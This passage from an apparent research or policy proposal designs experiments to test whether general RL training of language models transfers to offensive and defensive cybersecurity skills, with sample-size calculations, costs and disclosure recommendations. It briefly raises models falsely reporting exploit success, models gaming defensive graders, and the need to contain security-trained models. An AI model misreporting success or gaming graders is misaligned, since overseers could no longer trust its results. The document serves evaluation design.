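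The wording of the prompt can strongly affect the measured benefit of training. Normann and colleagues retested their privilege-escalation models with three different prompts. The untrained model's success rate fell from 42.1% with the most detailed prompt to 21.7% with the shortest, while the fully trained model stayed between 88.3% and 91.7%. The measured benefit of training was therefore 46 to 50 percentage points with the most detailed prompt and 67 to 70 with the shortest. The experiment should test every copy with several prompts, including at least one that was not used to train any of them.

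All copies should have the same limits on tokens and time, and the team should plot their scores against the tokens they used.

The team must decide in advance which saved version of each copy to test. Mehta and colleagues committed to the final version and tuned no settings on their test benchmarks. Choosing the best version on separate validation tasks is also fair if every copy gets the same number of tries. The plan should be public before training begins. McFadden and colleagues recommend specifying exactly what an agent can see and do, how its environment responds, and how the reward works.

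The test tasks should come from flaws disclosed after the training data ends, in projects that none of the copies practised on. Such flaws are becoming less scarce. Normann and colleagues report that Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in Firefox in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. But those flaws are all in one browser, and the test needs flaws from many programs.

On the offensive side, the test should cover proofs of concept, exploits and attacks on small networks. Some targets should have no exploitable flaw. Every machine in Normann and colleagues' test was vulnerable, so their test could not show whether a model would report a false success or stop when there was nothing to exploit.

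Defensive tests are harder to find. Of the roughly fifteen benchmarks in Epoch AI's security index, only Microsoft's CTI-REALM is explicitly about defence. In it, a model reads reports about attackers and writes rules to detect them in logs. Another candidate is VLoc Bench, a set of 500 tasks in which a model must locate a vulnerability in an unfamiliar software project. *Antares* (2026), which describes small models trained for that purpose, uses it. The study would also need patching tasks, and triage tasks in which many of the alerts are false alarms.

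### How many tasks the test needs

Suppose the general copy would solve 30% of all possible tasks of some kind and the security copy 36%. The usual standard is a 5% risk of reporting a difference that isn't there and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If each copy gets its own tasks, the number required per copy is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.36 × 0.64) ÷ 0.06² ≈ 960

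The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% power. The middle bracket adds the variances of a single pass-or-fail result for each copy, and 0.06 is the difference to detect. Five copies would need 4,800 tasks.

Giving every copy the same tasks is much more efficient, as Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. A task that is hard for one copy is usually hard for the others, and comparing results task by task removes the variation this causes. Suppose the security copy alone solves 14% of the tasks, the general copy alone solves 8%, and both succeed or both fail on the remaining 78%. The variance of the difference is then 0.14 + 0.08 − 0.06² = 0.216, compared with 0.440 under the previous formula. The number of tasks needed falls to about 470, and all five copies can use the same set.

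Repeated attempts help less. Miller splits the variance into two parts:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ²/K) ÷ 0.06²

Here K is the number of attempts per task, and σ² is the random variation between attempts at the same task, summed over the two copies. The other part, ω², measures how much the true difference between the copies varies from task to task. More attempts per task shrink only the random part. The table assumes that the 0.216 is the sum of 0.100 for ω² and 0.116 for σ².

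| Attempts per task | Tasks needed | Attempts per copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 470 | 470 |
| 4 | 280 | 1,120 |
| 16 | 235 | 3,760 |
| Unlimited | 220 | – |

A set of 100 tasks is not enough, however often the copies attempt them. For example, *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of how language models edit program files, used 36 tasks with 13 repetitions each, or 468 comparisons per model. Because results on the same task were so similar, those 468 comparisons provided only as much information as about 38 to 195 independent ones, depending on the model and the outcome.

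Tasks from the same project cause a similar problem. CyberGym's 1,507 tasks come from 188 projects, and a task picked at random belongs to a project with about 25 tasks. If results within a project correlate at 0.1, the required number of tasks grows by a factor of 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, to about 1,600. Taking no more than five tasks from any project reduces the factor to 1.4 and the number to about 660. Miller found that ignoring this kind of grouping made the standard error on one reading test look a third of its true size.

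Five copies also allow ten pairwise comparisons, which would have a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive if they were independent and no real differences existed. The team should therefore decide in advance that its main comparison is between the general and security copies, made once for offence and once for defence. Halving the accepted false-positive risk for each of these two tests, from 5% to 2.5%, raises the number of tasks needed from 470 to about 570, or 800 with the allowance for grouping. *evalci* (2026) describes free software that corrects the remaining comparisons, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's methods to more than two models.

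About 800 offensive and 800 defensive tasks, with each copy attempting every task once, would therefore be enough to measure pass@1. To measure pass@16, each copy could make 15 more attempts at a random 200 of those tasks.

Most existing tests have too few tasks. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes dividing the number of tasks a test has by the number it needs. A value below 1 means the test is too small to detect the chosen difference between two models reliably, not that the models are equally good. If a test needs 800 tasks, the value is about 0.6 for VLoc Bench and 0.05 for Cybench.

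These calculations leave out random variation between training runs. Two runs with identical settings produce slightly different models, and testing one of them on more tasks won't show how typical it is. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, scores on a standard mathematics test had a standard deviation of 2 points across four repetitions of the same reinforcement learning. If security scores varied as much, 470 ungrouped tasks and one run per copy would detect the 6-point difference only about 39% of the time. Five runs per copy would raise that to about 83%.

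### What each result would mean

| Result | Likely meaning | What a team should do |
|---|---|---|
| General matches security on offence and defence | Skills from general training carry over | Use better general models and spend little on security training |
| General matches security on offence but not on defence | Attacking depends mainly on skills that programming also teaches; defending needs something more | Spend the security budget on defensive tasks |
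| General matches security on defence but not on offence | Repairing code resembles programming, but exploitation needs specialist knowledge | Train on exploits only if the work requires them |
| Security is well ahead on both | Security needs training of its own | Build or buy environments |
| Security is ahead only on the kinds of task it practised | The method works, but gains don't spread within security | Build environments for each kind of task that matters |
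| Mixed beats both general and security | Each kind of training makes the other more useful | Split the budget |
| Imitation matches security | Advances in reinforcement learning add little here | Collect good records of successful attempts |
| No copy beats the untrained one | The training was too short, the tasks too hard or the graders faulty | Fix the experiment, which has shown nothing about transfer |

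Showing that two models match takes more than finding no significant difference, since a small enough test will find none between almost any two models. The team should choose a margin in advance and show that the true difference lies within it. For a margin of 6 points, that takes about 520 tasks attempted by both copies, if the copies are equally good and get different results on 22% of the tasks. For 3 points, it takes about 2,100. Both figures would be higher for tasks grouped by project.

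The result in the second row would be the most useful to a defensive programme and the easiest to misread. The security copy will have practised with defensive graders, so it may have learned what they reward, such as how readily to raise an alarm. Testing with a different scoring rule would show whether its lead depends on that. The team should also report patching and triage separately. If the general copy matches the security copy on patching but does worse on triage, the important difference is between working on code and working with uncertain evidence, and a programme for all defensive work would waste money on patching.

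Comparing the gains in pass@1 and pass@16 would help to show whether training gave a copy new skills or made old ones more reliable.

A copy's progress during training is a poor guide to how much it will improve on other tasks. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), a small model trained on games did badly at them, yet its algebra score rose by 21.8%. The team should run the full test on every copy, even one whose training seems to have failed.

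### Model size, cost and who could do it

A result from a small model may not hold for a large one. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on one subject at a time and tested it on the others. Mathematics, programming and science, which pretraining covers well, gained from training on other subjects, but scores on the hardest tests rose little or not at all. A larger model has usually learned more about security in pretraining, so general training may improve its security work more. The experiment should therefore use at least three model sizes, for example 4, 30 and 300 billion parameters. If the transfer ratio rises steadily with size, results from the small models will underestimate how much general training helps frontier models.

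A university group could afford the smallest version of this experiment. Reinforcement learning for Normann and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model took about 11.5 hours on four H100 graphics cards. They estimate a cost of $121 per model, including supervised fine-tuning, so five runs for each of the three copies that use reinforcement learning would cost about $1,800. Tasks based on real software would cost more because each attempt takes longer.

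The experiment would cost more with large models. Xiaomi spent $0.9 million on reinforcement learning for its 310-billion-parameter model and $2.6 million for its model with about a trillion. Training three copies once each would cost $2.7 million for the smaller model or $7.8 million for the larger, although shorter runs might be enough to compare them. Mehta and colleagues used a cheaper method on another trillion-parameter model. They left its original parameters unchanged and trained a small set of added ones, called an adapter, on 64 H200 graphics cards. The run took 108 steps of 128 attempts each, or about 13,800 attempts.

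Testing is affordable by comparison. Each copy would make 4,600 attempts across 1,600 tasks, including the extra attempts for pass@16. At $2 per attempt, roughly what CyberGym cost with 2025 models, testing five copies would cost $46,000.

Xiaomi and Surge AI have the models, tasks and software for the large version of the experiment. Both have a stake in the result, so a body such as AISI should choose the test tasks and keep them secret until training ends. Only developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic could run the experiment on a frontier model. They also have the strongest containment, which the security copies would need at that size.

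### Learning from models that already exist

Some useful comparisons need no new training. To test its grading method, Xiaomi trained versions of its 310-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on code alone. If it kept the checkpoints, it could run them on CyberGym and ExploitGym and compare their scores with the starting model's. Surge AI could do the same with the model that Mehta and colleagues trained on programming and command-line tasks, after removing any training tasks that involve security. Either comparison would measure capability transfer in a large model for only the cost of running the tests. Calculating a transfer ratio would also require a copy trained on security.

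Outsiders can use published scores. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) shows how to estimate a model's general ability from its results on standard benchmarks, without knowing how much computation went into it. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the method drew on seven benchmark scores for 77 models and predicted performance better than computation or parameter counts did. An analyst could extend it to security by fitting this equation to many models:

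log-odds of the security score = a + b × general ability + residual

The log-odds is the logarithm of the odds of success, and the residual is the part of the log-odds that general ability doesn't explain. A large positive residual suggests that a model had security training, whether or not its developer disclosed it. In one of OpenAI's pairs, extra training multiplied GPT-5.5-Cyber's odds of success on ExploitGym by 1.9, which would add about 0.6 to the residual if its general ability stayed the same.

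The analyst would have to correct for tests that nobody can complete. ExploitGym estimates that only 60–70% of its flaws allow the required attack, so Epoch AI treats 65% as a perfect score. The general-ability measure must also leave out security tests, or it will explain part of the security score by definition.

A more serious weakness is that if developers have added more security training with each generation, security training and general ability have risen together, and the regression will attribute the effects of both to general ability. Small residuals would then look like strong evidence for transfer even though every model had practised on security tasks. Adding more models won't solve this, so the analyst needs to know what the models were trained on.

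Developers could supply that information without publishing a single task. The most useful disclosures would be:

- the share of security tasks at each stage of training, including stages that a model inherits from its predecessors, with a statement of whether the share counts tasks, tokens or computation;
- the kinds of security task, such as CTF puzzles, exploits or patches;
- security scores before and after each stage, with refusals counted separately;
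- whether the pretraining data included write-ups of attacks.

Xiaomi has published part of this, including the 4% share of security tasks in its reinforcement learning. Anthropic could explain what changed between the early version of Mythos Preview, which Epoch AI found to be close to GPT-5.5, and the much stronger version it released in April. If the later training contained no security tasks, the difference between the two versions would be the best evidence yet for capability transfer in frontier models. A developer that considers its training mixture a trade secret could show it to AISI in confidence and let AISI publish only whether each stage included security practice.
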